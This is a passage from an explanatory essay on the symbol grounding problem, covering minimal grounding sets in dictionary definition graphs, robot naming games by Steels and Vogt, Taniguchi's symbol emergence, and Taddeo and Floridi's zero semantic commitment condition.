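The method comes from *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues, 2008), which treats a dictionary as a directed graph. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from each defining word to the word it helps define, so "horse" and "stripe" both point to "zebra". In the full-size studies, the researchers kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and ignored grammar and word order. They also assumed that a reader learns a word once they know all the remaining words in its definition.

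A grounding set is any set of words that, once known, lets a reader learn all the others from definitions. A minimal grounding set has the fewest words possible.

If two words define each other, a reader who knows neither can't learn them from their definitions, and longer circles of definitions have the same problem. Blondin Massé and colleagues prove that a set of words is a grounding set, meaning that a reader who knows those words can learn the rest from definitions, exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle. Mathematicians call such a set a feedback vertex set, so the smallest possible grounding set is a minimum feedback vertex set.

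If the set misses a circle, the reader can never learn a first word in that circle, because each word's definition contains another word from it. If the set includes a word from every circle, the reader can learn all the remaining words. From any unknown word, we can trace back to an unknown word in its definition, then to an unknown word in that word's definition, and so on. The trail can't return to a word it has already passed, because that would be a circle of unknown words. Since the dictionary is finite, the trail must end at a word whose defining words the reader already knows. The reader learns that word, and the same argument applies to those that remain.

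### A dictionary of eight words

The following dictionary is small enough to solve by hand.

| Word | Definition | Defining words |
|---|---|---|
| animal | something with life | life |
| life | what is in every animal | animal |
| horse | an animal that was a foal | animal, foal |
| foal | an animal that will be a horse | animal, horse |
| stripe | a line on an animal | line, animal |
| line | something like a stripe | stripe |
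| zebra | a horse with stripes | horse, stripe |
| zorse | a foal of a horse and a zebra | foal, horse, zebra |

A dictionary's kernel is what remains after repeatedly removing every word that helps to define no other remaining word. "Zorse" appears in no definition, so it is removed first. "Zebra" helped to define only "zorse", so it is removed next. Each of the other six words still helps to define another, so these six make up the kernel. Every dictionary has exactly one kernel, which contains all the minimal grounding sets because a word outside it can't be part of a circle of definitions.

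The kernel has three circles: "animal" and "life", "horse" and "foal", and "stripe" and "line". The circles share no words, so a reader must learn at least three words from experience, and either word from each circle is enough. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal grounding sets.

Suppose the reader knows "life", "foal" and "line". The other words follow in this order:

1. "animal", from "life"
2. "horse", from "animal" and "foal", and "stripe", from "line" and "animal"
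3. "zebra", from "horse" and "stripe"
4. "zorse", from "foal", "horse" and "zebra"

A reader who starts with "animal", "horse" and "stripe" needs only two rounds. It is also easier to point at a horse than at life. But both sets have three words, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

The kernel divides into strongly connected components. Each is a group of words, as large as possible, in which a chain of definitions leads from any word to any other. The core consists of the components that no arrow enters from outside. Here it is "animal" and "life", whose definitions use no other words. The remaining two pairs are satellites. The core is not enough to define the whole dictionary, since someone who knows only "animal" and "life" cannot learn "horse" or "foal". *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (Picard, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2009) described the core and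 illustrated it with a similar toy dictionary, which also has eight minimal sets.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

One can easily check whether a given set works by looking up words until no more become learnable. Finding the smallest such set is much harder, because thousands of circles overlap in a real dictionary, and the best word for breaking one circle depends on which words are chosen to break the others. The computer scientist Richard Karp showed in 1972 that the minimum feedback vertex set problem is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every graph would also give fast ways to solve a large class of other problems for which none are known. With the known methods, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

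Dictionaries are easier than the worst case. Reducing one to its kernel removes most of the words, and no circle crosses from one strongly connected component to another, so each component is a separate problem. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues gave what remained to an optimiser as an integer program. Let x(w) be 1 if word w is in the set and 0 if it is not:

```
minimise   the sum of x(w) over all words w
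such that  the sum of x(w) over the words in C is at least 1,
           for every circle C
```

There are too many circles to list, so the researchers added them to the program only as needed. This produced the smallest possible sets for two small dictionaries. For two large ones, several days of computation produced nearly optimal sets, and slightly smaller ones may exist.

### Four English dictionaries

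The small dictionaries were the Cambridge International Dictionary of English and the Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English, both for learners. Their publishers meant to use only about 2,000 common words across all the definitions, but the researchers found that many definitions broke this rule. The large ones were Merriam-Webster and WordNet, a database of English words. For each word, the counts include only the first meaning under each part of speech.

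| | Cambridge | Longman | Merriam-Webster | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 25,132 | 31,026 | 91,388 | 85,195 |
| Kernel | 2,241 (8.9%) | 2,326 (7.5%) | 10,955 (12.0%) | 9,802 (11.5%) |
| Core | 2,009 (8.0%) | 1,786 (5.8%) | 7,977 (8.7%) | 6,392 (7.5%) |
| Satellites | 232 (0.9%) | 540 (1.7%) | 2,978 (3.3%) | 3,410 (4.0%) |
| Minimal set | 373 (1.5%) | 452 (1.5%) | 1,396 (1.5%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |

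Each dictionary has a vast number of minimal sets, and every one that the researchers computed draws on both the core and the satellites.

These shares depend on the size of the dictionary, so they are not constants of English. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also had people play a game in which a player defines a word, then the words in that definition, and so on until every word has a definition. The resulting dictionaries averaged 182 words. Their kernels contained over 90 per cent of the words, and their minimal sets 18 per cent. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, analysed eight dictionaries, including an illustrated children's dictionary of 3,213 words, of which 1,291, or 40 per cent, were in the kernel. Larger dictionaries have proportionally smaller kernels largely because they list many rare words that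 are not used to define other words.

The absolute numbers also vary with how researchers prepare the text. Picard, Lord and colleagues (2013), in *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon*, reported minimal sets of 2,254 words for Longman and 1,973 for Cambridge, about five times the later figures. Their kernels were also about twice as large, so the earlier and later studies evidently used different graphs of the same dictionaries.

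The number also depends on how the definitions are written. Bullock (2011), in *NSM + LDOCE*, rewrote the definitions of Longman's 2,000 defining words without circles, using mainly the "semantic primes" of Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a tiny vocabulary that its proponents consider basic to all languages. According to a page about the project, *NSM-LDOCE Non-Circular Dictionary* (2016), a program found the circular chains, and rewording one definition was enough to break most of them. Three chains required new tentative primes, among them "colour" and "number". So 452 is the minimum for Longman's definitions as its editors wrote them, and definitions written to avoid circles could start from a much smaller base.

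### Which words end up in the middle

Blondin Massé and colleagues expected the basic words to be learned early and to refer to concrete things. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues tested this with published word ratings. In all four dictionaries, core words were on average the most frequent and the earliest learned, followed by satellite words and then the rest.

The effects were not large, and those for age and concreteness shrank considerably once the researchers allowed for word frequency. The ages are adults' estimates of when they learned each word. Lexicographers prefer to define rare words with common ones, and people learn common words early, which could explain at least part of the pattern. The researchers leave the role of frequency open.

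In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad now describes the minimal set as perhaps 1,000 words "among those that children learn earliest". This claim goes beyond the evidence, which consists of averages. In the eight-word dictionary, "life", "foal" and "line" are as good a base as "animal", "horse" and "stripe".

The findings on concreteness are inconsistent. In the 2013 study, the core was more concrete than the rest of the dictionary, while the satellites were more abstract once the researchers controlled for age and frequency. In the 2014 study, which had ratings for many more words, the satellites were the most concrete part, and the core was no more concrete than the words outside the kernel. The 2014 paper is also inconsistent about the minimal sets. According to its text, the core words in these sets are less concrete than randomly chosen core words, but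 according to a figure caption they are more concrete.

Levary, Eckmann and colleagues (2011), in *Self reference in word definitions*, suggest why the core might not be especially concrete. They compared a core of 1,595 nouns from WordNet with Basic English, a vocabulary of 850 words that the linguist Charles Ogden (of the semiotic triangle) thought sufficient for daily life. The core contained only about half of the Basic English nouns. It lacked "apple", "brick", "hammer" and "glove", which are useful but easy to define with more general words. These words are also easy to learn by seeing and handling the objects, so the words most useful for definitions need not be the easiest to learn from experience.

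### Words with several senses

Most of these graphs use only the first meaning of each word, which can cause errors. Blondin Massé and colleagues give the example of "dominant", defined as the fifth note of a musical scale of eight notes. Longman lists 16 meanings of "scale", and the musical one is not the most common, so a graph built from first meanings connects "dominant" to the wrong kind of scale.

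Levary and colleagues tried to keep the different senses of a word apart by using a version of WordNet in which software had marked the intended sense of each defining word. They counted each sense separately and kept only nouns. The core still contained 6,310 of the 79,689 noun senses, but circles of more than five words usually contained a mistake. One ran from "railcar" through "rails", "bar", "weapon", "instrument", "skill" and "train" back to "railcar", because the software had confused training someone with a train on a track. Short circles mostly made sense. When the researchers kept only the links in short circles and divided the largest groups further, the core separated into 386 clusters, such as "winner", "contestant" and "competition".

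The huge connected core is therefore partly a product of misread words. The effect on the minimal sets is harder to determine. Deleting a false arrow can only remove circles, which would make the sets smaller, but separating the senses of a word also adds entries that need definitions.

Goulet and colleagues approached the problem with Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that turns a sentence into a graph of concepts and gives each concept a numbered sense label. For example, "admonish" has one label for warning someone and another for scolding. This didn't solve the problem, because different definitions often received the same label. The researchers could use only 59,411 of Merriam-Webster's 301,240 definitions. They conclude that the notation is only "more or less well suited" to separating senses.

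Their work on ordinary dictionary graphs is more useful for the count. They applied reductions that simplify a graph without changing the answer, which took minutes on a desktop computer. For Longman, the reductions identified 390 members of a smallest set and left 436 words undecided, so the set must have between 390 and 826 words. The earlier figure of 452 falls within this range, although the two graphs are not identical. Sixty-one words remained undecided in all eight dictionaries, including "animal", "eat", "hand" and "water", but also "law", "mind" and "number".

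### From the graph to a learner

In the graph, a word counts as learned even if its definition is poor, and Blondin Massé and colleagues accept that definitions rarely give the full conditions for a word to apply. But the rule is also too strict in requiring every word in a definition to be known, because people can often follow a definition without knowing them all. The researchers suggest requiring only some percentage of the words, which could make the base smaller.

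Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expect people to combine experience with verbal explanation throughout their lives. They call it "almost certainly false" that people learn a minimal set of words and then read the dictionary, and nobody else in the group thinks so either. Picard and colleagues wondered in 2013 whether anyone could manage with only a minimal set, or whether learners need some redundancy. The group still holds that the first words must come from direct experience. Harnad adds that these words must be grounded for the learner but not for the source, so people can learn from a printed dictionary.

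The theorem proves that a learner needs some information from outside the definitions, but not that this information must come from the senses. The graph would be the same if the base words were innate, or if the learner had worked them out from how people use them in sentences. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues reject the second possibility by extending Harnad's argument about the dictionary to associations between words. The graphs contain only definitions, so they provide no new evidence for that extension.

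## Can robots create meaningful words without being taught them?

Steels argues that robots can, and that some already have. In his view, a robot has grounded symbols only if it develops for itself both its words and the categories they name. His evidence comes from language games, repeated exchanges in which agents try to name or pick out an object and adjust their words and categories when they fail. The term "language game" comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who stressed that a word's meaning depends on the situation in which people use it.

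### Who supplies the categories

The robot Shakey fails this test because its designers programmed the links between its words and the world. Steels adds that by the late 1970s, AI researchers had largely given up programming such links by hand because the methods for recognising things had to be hugely complicated and sensitive to context. They turned to supervised learning, in which people show a system examples and counterexamples of when a word applies. The networks that learned "horse" and "stripes" from images worked this way. So did a robot built by Deb Roy and collaborators, which learned from sample sentences paired with scenes.

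These systems learn their own ways of recognising things, but Steels denies that they solve the problem. A person still selects the examples, and the words and categories come from an existing human language. Steels believes that supervised learning will never be enough, however well it works.

Steels sets a higher standard than Harnad. Steels says Harnad requires a robot to establish its links to the world autonomously, but the network in Harnad's design learns names from a trainer's corrections. Harnad requires only that the link, once learned, work without an interpreter. Children also learn most of their words from other people, and nobody concludes that a child's word "horse" has only a borrowed meaning. Steels's standard is more useful for the separate question of how a group could develop categories and words when nobody has any to teach.

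### Naming four lamps

In Vogt's experiment, two LEGO robots had to name four lamps, starting with no words or categories. Each lamp stood at a different height, and each robot had four light sensors, one at the height of each lamp. Each robot also had two motors and a radio, and a PC did most of the processing.

In every game, one robot is the speaker and the other is the hearer. Each turns on the spot and records the light reaching its sensors. The program filters out noise and divides the recording into segments, one for each peak of light, on the assumption that each peak comes from one lamp. These segments form the robot's context for that game. The two contexts often differ, because the robots stand in different places and sometimes miss a lamp.

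The program then turns each segment into a feature vector, a list of four numbers. It divides the highest reading from each sensor by the highest reading from any sensor in that segment. If the four highest readings were 200, 50, 20 and 10, the vector would be (1, 0.25, 0.1, 0.05). This division makes near and distant lamps comparable, and the sensor at the lamp's height gets a 1.

Each robot next plays a discrimination game by itself. It has several sets of prototypes, from coarse to fine, and in each set it assigns a segment to the category with the nearest prototype. A segment s therefore has a set of categories, C(s). The speaker picks a segment at random as the topic, t, and looks for categories that apply to the topic but to nothing else in its context, S. These form the distinctive category set:

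```
DC(t) = { c in C(t) : c is not in C(s), for every s in S except t }
```

Suppose the robot sees three lamps. The first belongs to categories A and D, the second to A and E, and the third to B and F. If the first lamp is the topic, the robot rules out A because the second lamp shares it, which leaves D. Without the finer category D, no category would distinguish the first lamp from the others, and the robot would fail.

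After such a failure, the robot creates new prototypes. It picks one of the topic's four features at random and finds the coarsest set of prototypes that still has room for another value of that feature. It then combines the new value with values from prototypes already in the set. Vogt used this method because it builds categories faster than storing the topic's whole vector.

To name the topic, the speaker starts with its highest-scoring distinctive category and transmits the word most strongly linked to it. If none of its distinctive categories has a word, it may invent one, such as "tyfo", from random consonants and vowels. The hearer is not told which lamp the speaker has chosen, so it finds distinctive categories for every segment in its own context and picks the segment that best fits the word.

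The game succeeds if both robots picked the same lamp. Each link between a word and a category has a score, q, which changes after the game. The learning rate, r, is a constant between 0 and 1:

```
after success:       used link        q becomes r*q + (1 - r)
                     competing links  q becomes r*q
after a wrong guess: used link        q becomes r*q
```

If r were 0.9, a score of 0.5 would rise to 0.55 after a success and fall to 0.45 after a wrong guess. Competing links connect the same word to another category, or the same category to another word. After a success, the robot also moves the category's prototype slightly towards the feature vector it has just matched. If the hearer guesses wrong or does not know the word, it links the word to the distinctive categories of another segment, chosen at random. No one tells the hearer which lamp the speaker meant, so it can only find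 out over many games.

### What the robots achieved

Vogt recorded the sensor readings from 1,000 games and used them to run the procedure ten times on a PC, for 10,000 games each time. Random guessing would succeed in 23.5 per cent of games. The best possible average was 79.5 per cent, because the robots did not always detect the same lamps. Their success rate was high after about 1,000 games and ended slightly below 80 per cent, nearly as high as their sensors allowed.

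The robots used 16 words successfully, but used only about seven of them often. Each lamp had two common names on average, and a common name nearly always referred to just one lamp. The robots had many times more categories than words, because a lamp produces different readings from different positions. Vogt (2002), in *The physical symbol grounding problem*, likewise reports that robots interpreted the same object differently on different occasions but usually gave it one name.

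This differs from Harnad's account, in which a system first finds the features that all horses share and then attaches a name to them. Vogt's robots had dozens of partial categories for a lamp, and only the word connected them. Communication therefore did some of the grouping that Harnad assigned to perception.

Learning was much slower without a teacher. Vogt compares the result with an experiment by Aude Billard and Gillian Hayes, in which a student robot learned from a teacher robot with a ready-made vocabulary. The student needed about 70 examples and then used the words correctly about 71 per cent of the time. Vogt's robots took more than ten times as long, because at first they invented different names for the same lamp and linked the same name to different lamps.

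Two features of the design made the task easier. First, each sensor corresponded to a lamp, so whichever sensor had a 1 in the feature vector already identified the lamp. Vogt had therefore done much of the sorting in advance, although the robots' categories did not use this rule directly. Second, after failing to make the robots show each other physically which lamp they meant, Vogt had the program compare their feature vectors and signal whether the vectors matched. Vogt calls this feedback an assumption and leaves the problem for later work.

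### Larger groups and human visitors

*The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes a much larger version that ran in public. It opened at an exhibition in Antwerp in June 1999, and a second series began in Cambridge and London in January 2000, with further sites in cities such as Paris, Brussels and Tokyo. Each site had a pair of movable cameras facing a board with coloured geometric shapes. The agents were programs that travelled between sites over the internet and used the cameras there as their bodies.

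As in Vogt's experiment, a speaker chose an object and a hearer tried to identify it from a word. The agents formed categories by splitting the range of a property, such as width or horizontal position, into halves and then into smaller parts, and they removed divisions that did not help in the games. One word, "bozopite", came to mean roughly "large" or "wide".

A word could have two meanings for a long time if both applied to the same objects. Steels gives the example of "sesubipu", which could mean "green" or "small" as long as the green object was also the smallest. When a larger green object appeared, the agents' interpretations diverged and the game could fail. Harnad's mushroom forager faced the same uncertainty with nobody to correct it. A partner helps to remove this uncertainty only if a game eventually includes an object that fits one meaning but not the other.

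Members of the public could create agents and teach them words, so some words came from people. These words could change meaning as the agents used them. A French speaker introduced *droite* ("right"), which the agents first used for objects on the right, then for objects at the bottom, and later for objects very far to the right. Steels explains that words from people were especially likely to drift because the teachers could not see which category an agent had linked to a word.

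Steels acknowledges that keeping the installation running left the team too little time to gather and analyse the data properly. The experiment shows that the method could work outside a laboratory, where the scenes and population change. It provides less evidence about how well the agents communicated than the smaller, more controlled studies do.

### Agreeing on colours

*Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language* (Steels and Belpaeme, 2005) tested whether agents need language to arrive at the same categories. The study simulated groups of ten agents and gave them measurements of light reflected by 1,269 coloured chips. In each game, the agents had to distinguish one chip from three others. In some groups, each agent learned alone, playing only these discrimination games. In others, the agents also named the chips to one another, pointed to the one they meant, and strengthened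 the categories that led to successful communication. In a third kind of group, the agents inherited their categories, with random mutations, from the most successful agents of the previous generation, rather than learning them.

All three methods produced agents that could tell the chips apart. To compare their categories, Steels and Belpaeme calculated the average distance between those of different agents, both within a group and between groups that had developed separately:

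| How agents got their categories | Distance within a group | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 9.22 to 9.83 | 10.14 to 11.25 |
| Learning with language | 0.30 to 0.55 | 3.83 to 6.08 |
| Inheritance | 0.05 to 0.40 | 3.67 to 6.26 |

The measure depends partly on how many categories the agents have, so the fairest comparison is across each row. Agents that learned alone differed from members of their own group almost as much as from strangers. Those that talked to each other were on average more than ten times closer to their own group. They succeeded in up to 90 per cent of naming games, compared with about 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Agents could also share categories by inheriting them, but that took many generations.

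These groups illustrate Saussure's claim that different languages divide up the same reality in different ways. Groups of agents with identical eyes and surroundings formed different categories, and the agents within each group came to share one division through language. But the agents could already distinguish colours without words, so the simulation does not support Saussure's stronger claim that thought has no divisions before language.

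Steels and Belpaeme also tested whether the colours of the real world could lead agents to the same categories. They took 25,000 pixels from photographs of nature and 25,000 from photographs of towns. Agents that learned alone from these pixels had more similar categories than agents that learned from evenly spread colours, but they still did not agree. Their categories were also hardly more like human ones, with a correlation of 0.615 for natural scenes and 0.580 for towns, compared with 0.562 for random colours.

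In a commentary on the article, the psychologist David Bimler notes that human languages divide colours in broadly similar ways, even when their speakers have long lived apart. The simulated groups did not converge like this. Bimler suggests that the uneven shape of human colour perception may be the constraint that the simulations lacked. Steels and Belpaeme do not claim to explain human colour words, and their results are better evidence that language can coordinate categories than that it is the main reason people share them.

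### Humanoid robots and proper names

In the robotic version of the colour game, QRIO humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall walk to a table of colour samples, and the hearer points to the sample it associates with the speaker's word. Steels reports that a population of 20 agents reached almost total success. The population can be larger than the number of robots because an agent's whole memory can move from one body to another. For the details, however, Steels refers readers to the 2005 simulation, where every agent perceived the colours identically, unlike robots standing on opposite sides of a table.

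Perspective matters even more for proper names. "Red" applies to anything of the right colour, but a name belongs to one object, which looks different from the front, from behind or lying on its side. *A boy named Sue* (Steels, Loetzsch and Spranger, 2016) studies this with the Grounded Naming Game, in which robots must agree on names for individual objects and so must also work out which views show the same object. In experiments, physical robots developed an effective system of names. Steels and colleagues conclude that agents can construct an object's identity socially, along with its name. This extends Vogt's finding about the lamps, since a name that works for two different views gives a robot a reason to connect them.

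Guessing what a new word means becomes harder as the number of possible meanings grows. The word could be the name of a particular block, or it could mean "red", "tall" or "on the left". *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots* calls this difficulty referential uncertainty. It starts with very simple games in simulation, moves to humanoid robots, and examines how more complex exchanges require more complex representations and ways of learning.

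### What Steels claims to have solved

When Steels says in the title of his 2008 chapter that the symbol grounding problem "has been solved", he means that researchers now understand enough to build groups of agents that develop their own grounded symbol systems. This claim is narrower than the title suggests. The agents form categories that matter for their task, connect them to the world through their sensors, and invent and negotiate words for them. The test is whether communication improves, because agents with uncoordinated words and categories would succeed only by chance.

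Steels's claim covers only words that a perceptual method can connect to things. Steels excludes "serendipity" because it is too abstract, and "holy water" because its meaning is cultural and holy water looks like any other water. Steels also does not claim that the experiments show how people acquire language, which is a question for psychologists.

In the same chapter, Steels sets a more demanding standard. A four-year-old called Monica drew a double-decker bus with many windows, many wheels and a large ticket conductor in the middle. She chose what mattered to her about buses and combined several points of view in one picture. Steels writes that the problem is solved only if we understand, at least in principle, how individuals choose meanings worth representing, take perspectives, and combine meanings. The colour game does not achieve this. In another experiment, robots developed words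 for spatial relations and marked whose point of view they were using, as in "my left" and "your left", so they took perspectives in a simple form. Choosing meanings worth representing remains the most difficult requirement, because the designers of the games had already decided what the agents would talk about.

In *How mobile robots can self-organise a vocabulary*, Vogt (2015) also calls grounding a technical problem rather than a philosophical one, but only on the assumption, taken from Peirce, that symbols have meaning by definition. A single agent could in principle solve this problem, but Vogt considers it much harder to explain how a group comes to share its symbols.

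### Whose success?

In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2015) argues that a symbol has meaning only if there is a right and a wrong way to use it, which requires goals. In Steels's experiments, the programmers choose the goal and the settings that achieve it, so Müller asks for whom the robots' communication is a success. Although the programmers no longer supply the word "red", they still supply the reason for distinguishing red from blue. Taddeo and Floridi's requirement that a solution presuppose no meaning would presumably rule out these experiments too, though Müller thinks no system can meet it.

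One reply is that animals don't choose their basic goals either. Evolution made them need food, but their hunger is still their own, so a goal can belong to an agent even if something else put it there. The comparison fits these robots less well, however, because an animal that keeps mistaking toadstools for mushrooms becomes ill or dies, whereas a robot that mistakes one colour for another only has some scores lowered. Müller mentions a similar objection from Ezequiel Di Paolo, that such systems have no desires and no precarious life to maintain. Steels's own view adds to the difficulty. He holds that a feature is meaningful only if it matters in some way, and colour matters to the robots only as part of the game.

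Müller also argues that the robots are still the purely syntactic devices that Searle criticised. They model some of the functions of communication, but "a model of lactation does not produce milk". Steels had already rejected this kind of comparison. Money, unlike milk, depends on conventions and institutions rather than chemistry, so European economies kept going when the euro replaced the franc and the mark. If meaning is more like money than milk, a robot could have it without a biological brain.

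The physical robots also communicate, rather than just modelling communication. One sends a signal, and another points to the object that the first had chosen. They are exchanging information about a real object, even if neither understands the exchange. Müller would probably grant this, since he distinguishes an easy grounding problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables agents to do, and the hard one is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning, including the experience of understanding. Müller places Steels's work under the easy problem and recommends that researchers concentrate on that problem. On that reading, Steels has made progress on the easy problem but has not answered Searle.

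A more practical question is whether the robots could learn without feedback, since agents that know whether they have succeeded have much less to guess. Vogt later studied cross-situational learning, in which agents receive no feedback and learn a word by tracking which possible meanings recur when they hear it. This worked well in a mathematical model, even when each situation offered many possible meanings, but it was much less effective when Vogt and others used robots, larger groups or a more realistic mix of common and rare words. Vogt concludes that learning a vocabulary of human size also requires corrections or joint attention, in which speaker and hearer attend to the same thing. Feedback therefore seems essential to the method, and people get it too. The weakness of Vogt's first experiment was only that a program provided the feedback instead of the robots themselves.

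### Words without a language

The words in these games are mostly labels. An agent can learn that "wabado" applies to a chip, but it has no way to say that red and green are opposites or that orange lies between red and yellow. Bimler notes that people also learn such relations through language. Colour-blind people know that red and green are opposites even though the colours may look alike to them. Deacon and Cangelosi identified this gap between labelling things and having a system of related symbols.

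Researchers have since extended the method to some grammar. Steels's group ran experiments in which agents developed a simple case grammar, which marks who did what to whom. Vogt simulated how words with parts that can be recombined might develop as one generation learns from another. These studies do not show how agents could acquire words such as "justice" or "serendipity", which refer to nothing an agent can point at. Steels's claim was not meant to cover such words.

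### From grounding to symbol emergence

In *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018), the roboticists Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues propose replacing Harnad's question of symbol grounding with the question of symbol emergence, which is how individuals and a society together produce and change a system of symbols. They object that Harnad's formulation treats the words people exchange and the tokens inside a mind as the same kind of thing, although brains probably use continuous patterns of activity rather than discrete tokens. They also object that it ignores how meanings differ between communities and change over time.

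The first complaint is only partly fair, because Harnad's 1990 design has nonsymbolic layers as well as symbols. The second is fair, since the design has one learner and a fixed set of names. Taniguchi and colleagues also prefer Peirce's account of signs to Saussure's, partly because they take Saussure's signified to be the thing a sign refers to, though Saussure left that thing out of the sign.

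Unlike Steels, Taniguchi and colleagues want robots that can join a human community, learn its language through everyday interaction and contribute new signs. If a person says "give me the cup", for example, the robot has to work out which cup, how to grasp it and where to bring it. They argue that concepts begin with action. An animal that repeats an action in varied circumstances can learn what has to be true beforehand and what will follow, and this knowledge amounts to a concept of the action. The concept gets a sign only at the end of this process. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that no computational model yet reproduces how people interpret signs in the real world.

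Taniguchi has since given the idea a mathematical form, the collective predictive coding hypothesis. According to predictive coding, a brain forms representations by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. Taniguchi extends this to groups, and treats a shared language as a representation that the members build together from what each perceives.

The model behind the hypothesis is another naming game, in which two agents attend to the same object and each has a current word for it. The speaker proposes a word. The hearer then compares how well the proposed word and its own current word fit its perception of the object, and accepts the proposal with this probability:

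```
min( 1,  P(hearer's perception | proposed word)
         / P(hearer's perception | current word) )
```

If the proposed word makes the hearer's perception twice as probable as the current word does, the hearer always accepts it. If it makes the perception only a quarter as probable, the hearer accepts it one time in four. The agents then swap roles. This procedure is a version of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a probability distribution. Over many exchanges, the agents' words come to reflect what both perceive, much as if one observer had both sets of senses, although neither agent can inspect the other's perceptions.

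This partly answers Müller, because nobody has to tell the agents whether a game succeeded. Each hearer judges a word by its own perceptions. But the designers still choose the statistical model, arrange for both agents to attend to the same object, and set good prediction as the goal.

Taniguchi also uses the hypothesis to explain why language models seem to contain so much information about a world they have never perceived. If a language combines what its speakers have perceived, a system without senses could get some of that information from text. The naming games do not test this, because every agent in them can compare the words with its own perceptions.

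## What would count as a solution?

People supplied something in every experiment described so far, whether training labels, the aim of a naming game or the statistical model behind it. Whether these experiments can still count as solutions to the grounding problem depends on what a solution may take for granted. Taddeo and Floridi allow very little, while philosophers who explain meaning by biological function allow much more, including a long history of natural selection.

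### The zero semantic commitment condition

Taddeo and Floridi take Harnad to be asking how an artificial agent could develop meanings for its symbols by itself and from scratch. They therefore require any solution to satisfy the zero semantic commitment condition, which has three clauses:

- The agent may not start with meanings or semantic abilities already built in.
- Nobody who already has a command of meanings may supply them from outside.
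- The agent may have other resources of its own, such as sensors, memory and learning algorithms, as long as none of them is already semantic.

Taddeo and Floridi test Harnad's design on an imaginary agent called PERC, which has a digital camera and neural networks but no meaningful symbols. PERC is supposed to watch its surroundings, extract the features that certain images share, and arrive at a category such as "quadruped animal". Taddeo and Floridi ask where this category comes from. If a trainer shows PERC labelled examples and corrects its answers, the trainer supplies the category. An unsupervised network groups the images without labels, but they argue that it still needs biases and feature detectors that a designer has built in, and that someone has to check afterwards whether its groups make sense.

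Instead of a general category, PERC might use one remembered horse to stand for all the others, much as George Berkeley proposed in reply to John Locke's account of general ideas. Taddeo and Floridi answer that something still has to group the horses into a class and choose which one represents it. If that horse is white, something must also make it stand for horses rather than white things.

The objection about labels is stronger than the one about checking, because labels bring a human category into the network, while the groups are the same whether or not anyone looks at them. The objection about built-in biases is harder to judge, since human eyes and brains have biases too.

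Taddeo and Floridi contrast children with KISMET, a robotic head at MIT that learned to say "green" to get a green object from its trainer. They accept that a child has an inborn readiness for language and learns from people who already speak one. They argue that we can't assume the same of a machine, because the question is how a machine could acquire such abilities in the first place. That question is legitimate, but it is about the origin of meaning, and a child's words could be grounded even if nobody could answer it.

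### Eight strategies and one verdict

Taddeo and Floridi apply the condition to eight proposals and reject them all. Besides Harnad, Mayo and Vogt, they consider Ron Sun, Paul Davidsson, Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen, Aude Billard and Kerstin Dautenhahn, and Paulina Varshavskaya, who worked with KISMET.

| Proposal | How symbols are supposed to get meaning | What Taddeo and Floridi think it presupposes |
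|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Names attach to categories learned from perception | Labels, built-in biases, outside checking |
| Mayo | The agent forms categories that help with its tasks | The tasks and functional criteria |
| Sun | The agent learns how objects serve its goals | Goals, rewards and punishments |
| Davidsson | A vision system learns to recognise a concept's instances | Selected descriptions and pre-sorted examples |
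| Vogt | Robots name their own categories in games | Robots that already interpret signs |
| Rosenstein and Cohen | The agent groups actions by how they unfold over time | A coordinate system and its conventions |
| Billard and Dautenhahn | Learners imitate a teacher | A teacher that knows the whole vocabulary |
| Varshavskaya | The robot uses words to satisfy its drives | A built-in protolanguage and a trainer's words |

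They do not claim that these systems fail in practice, only that none of them explains how an agent could ground its symbols unaided.

Rosenstein and Cohen's agent shows how hard it is to apply the condition consistently. The agent records its distance from an object at regular intervals, so readings of 2,000 and then 2,015 millimetres show that it is moving away. In a simulation of 100 encounters, the records fell into six groups, which the researchers could describe with words such as "chase", "contact" and "escape". A group's meaning is what it lets the agent predict. Taddeo and Floridi object that the programmer supplied the graph, with time on one axis and distance on the other. But storing numbers in order looks like the kind of computational resource that their third clause permits, and if a data format is already semantic, it is hard to think of a resource that isn't.

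Sun's agent learns by trial and error, but Taddeo and Floridi object that the programmer decides what counts as success. Sun suggested that an agent's purposes could evolve instead. Taddeo and Floridi answer that in artificial evolution the programmer still chooses the formula that determines which agents survive. This objection is also a problem for their own proposal.

### The two-machine agent

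In 2007, Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, described an agent that they believe does satisfy the condition. Their idea is that a symbol initially means an internal state that the agent enters by doing something. Their example is FOTOC, an imaginary robot that moves around a laboratory and has a light sensor on each side. It consists of two machines, which work as follows:

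1. Machine 1 deals with the laboratory. Whenever FOTOC turns left, for example, machine 1 enters a particular internal state.
2. Machine 2 receives this state in a coarser form, takes an unused symbol from a stock, and stores the two as a pair.
3. If the same state arrives again, or one that machine 2 cannot tell apart from it, machine 2 uses the stored symbol.

If e is what happens between FOTOC and the laboratory, and S is the resulting state, then:

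```
S      = f(e)
symbol = g(S) = g(f(e))
```

The coarser form makes the symbols somewhat general. A turn of 32 degrees to the left may reach machine 2 just as a left turn. If machine 2 also cannot tell left from right, one symbol covers every turn. Taddeo and Floridi call the state the symbol's meaning, but Floridi's 2011 book, which Müller quotes, more cautiously calls it a "proto-meaning".

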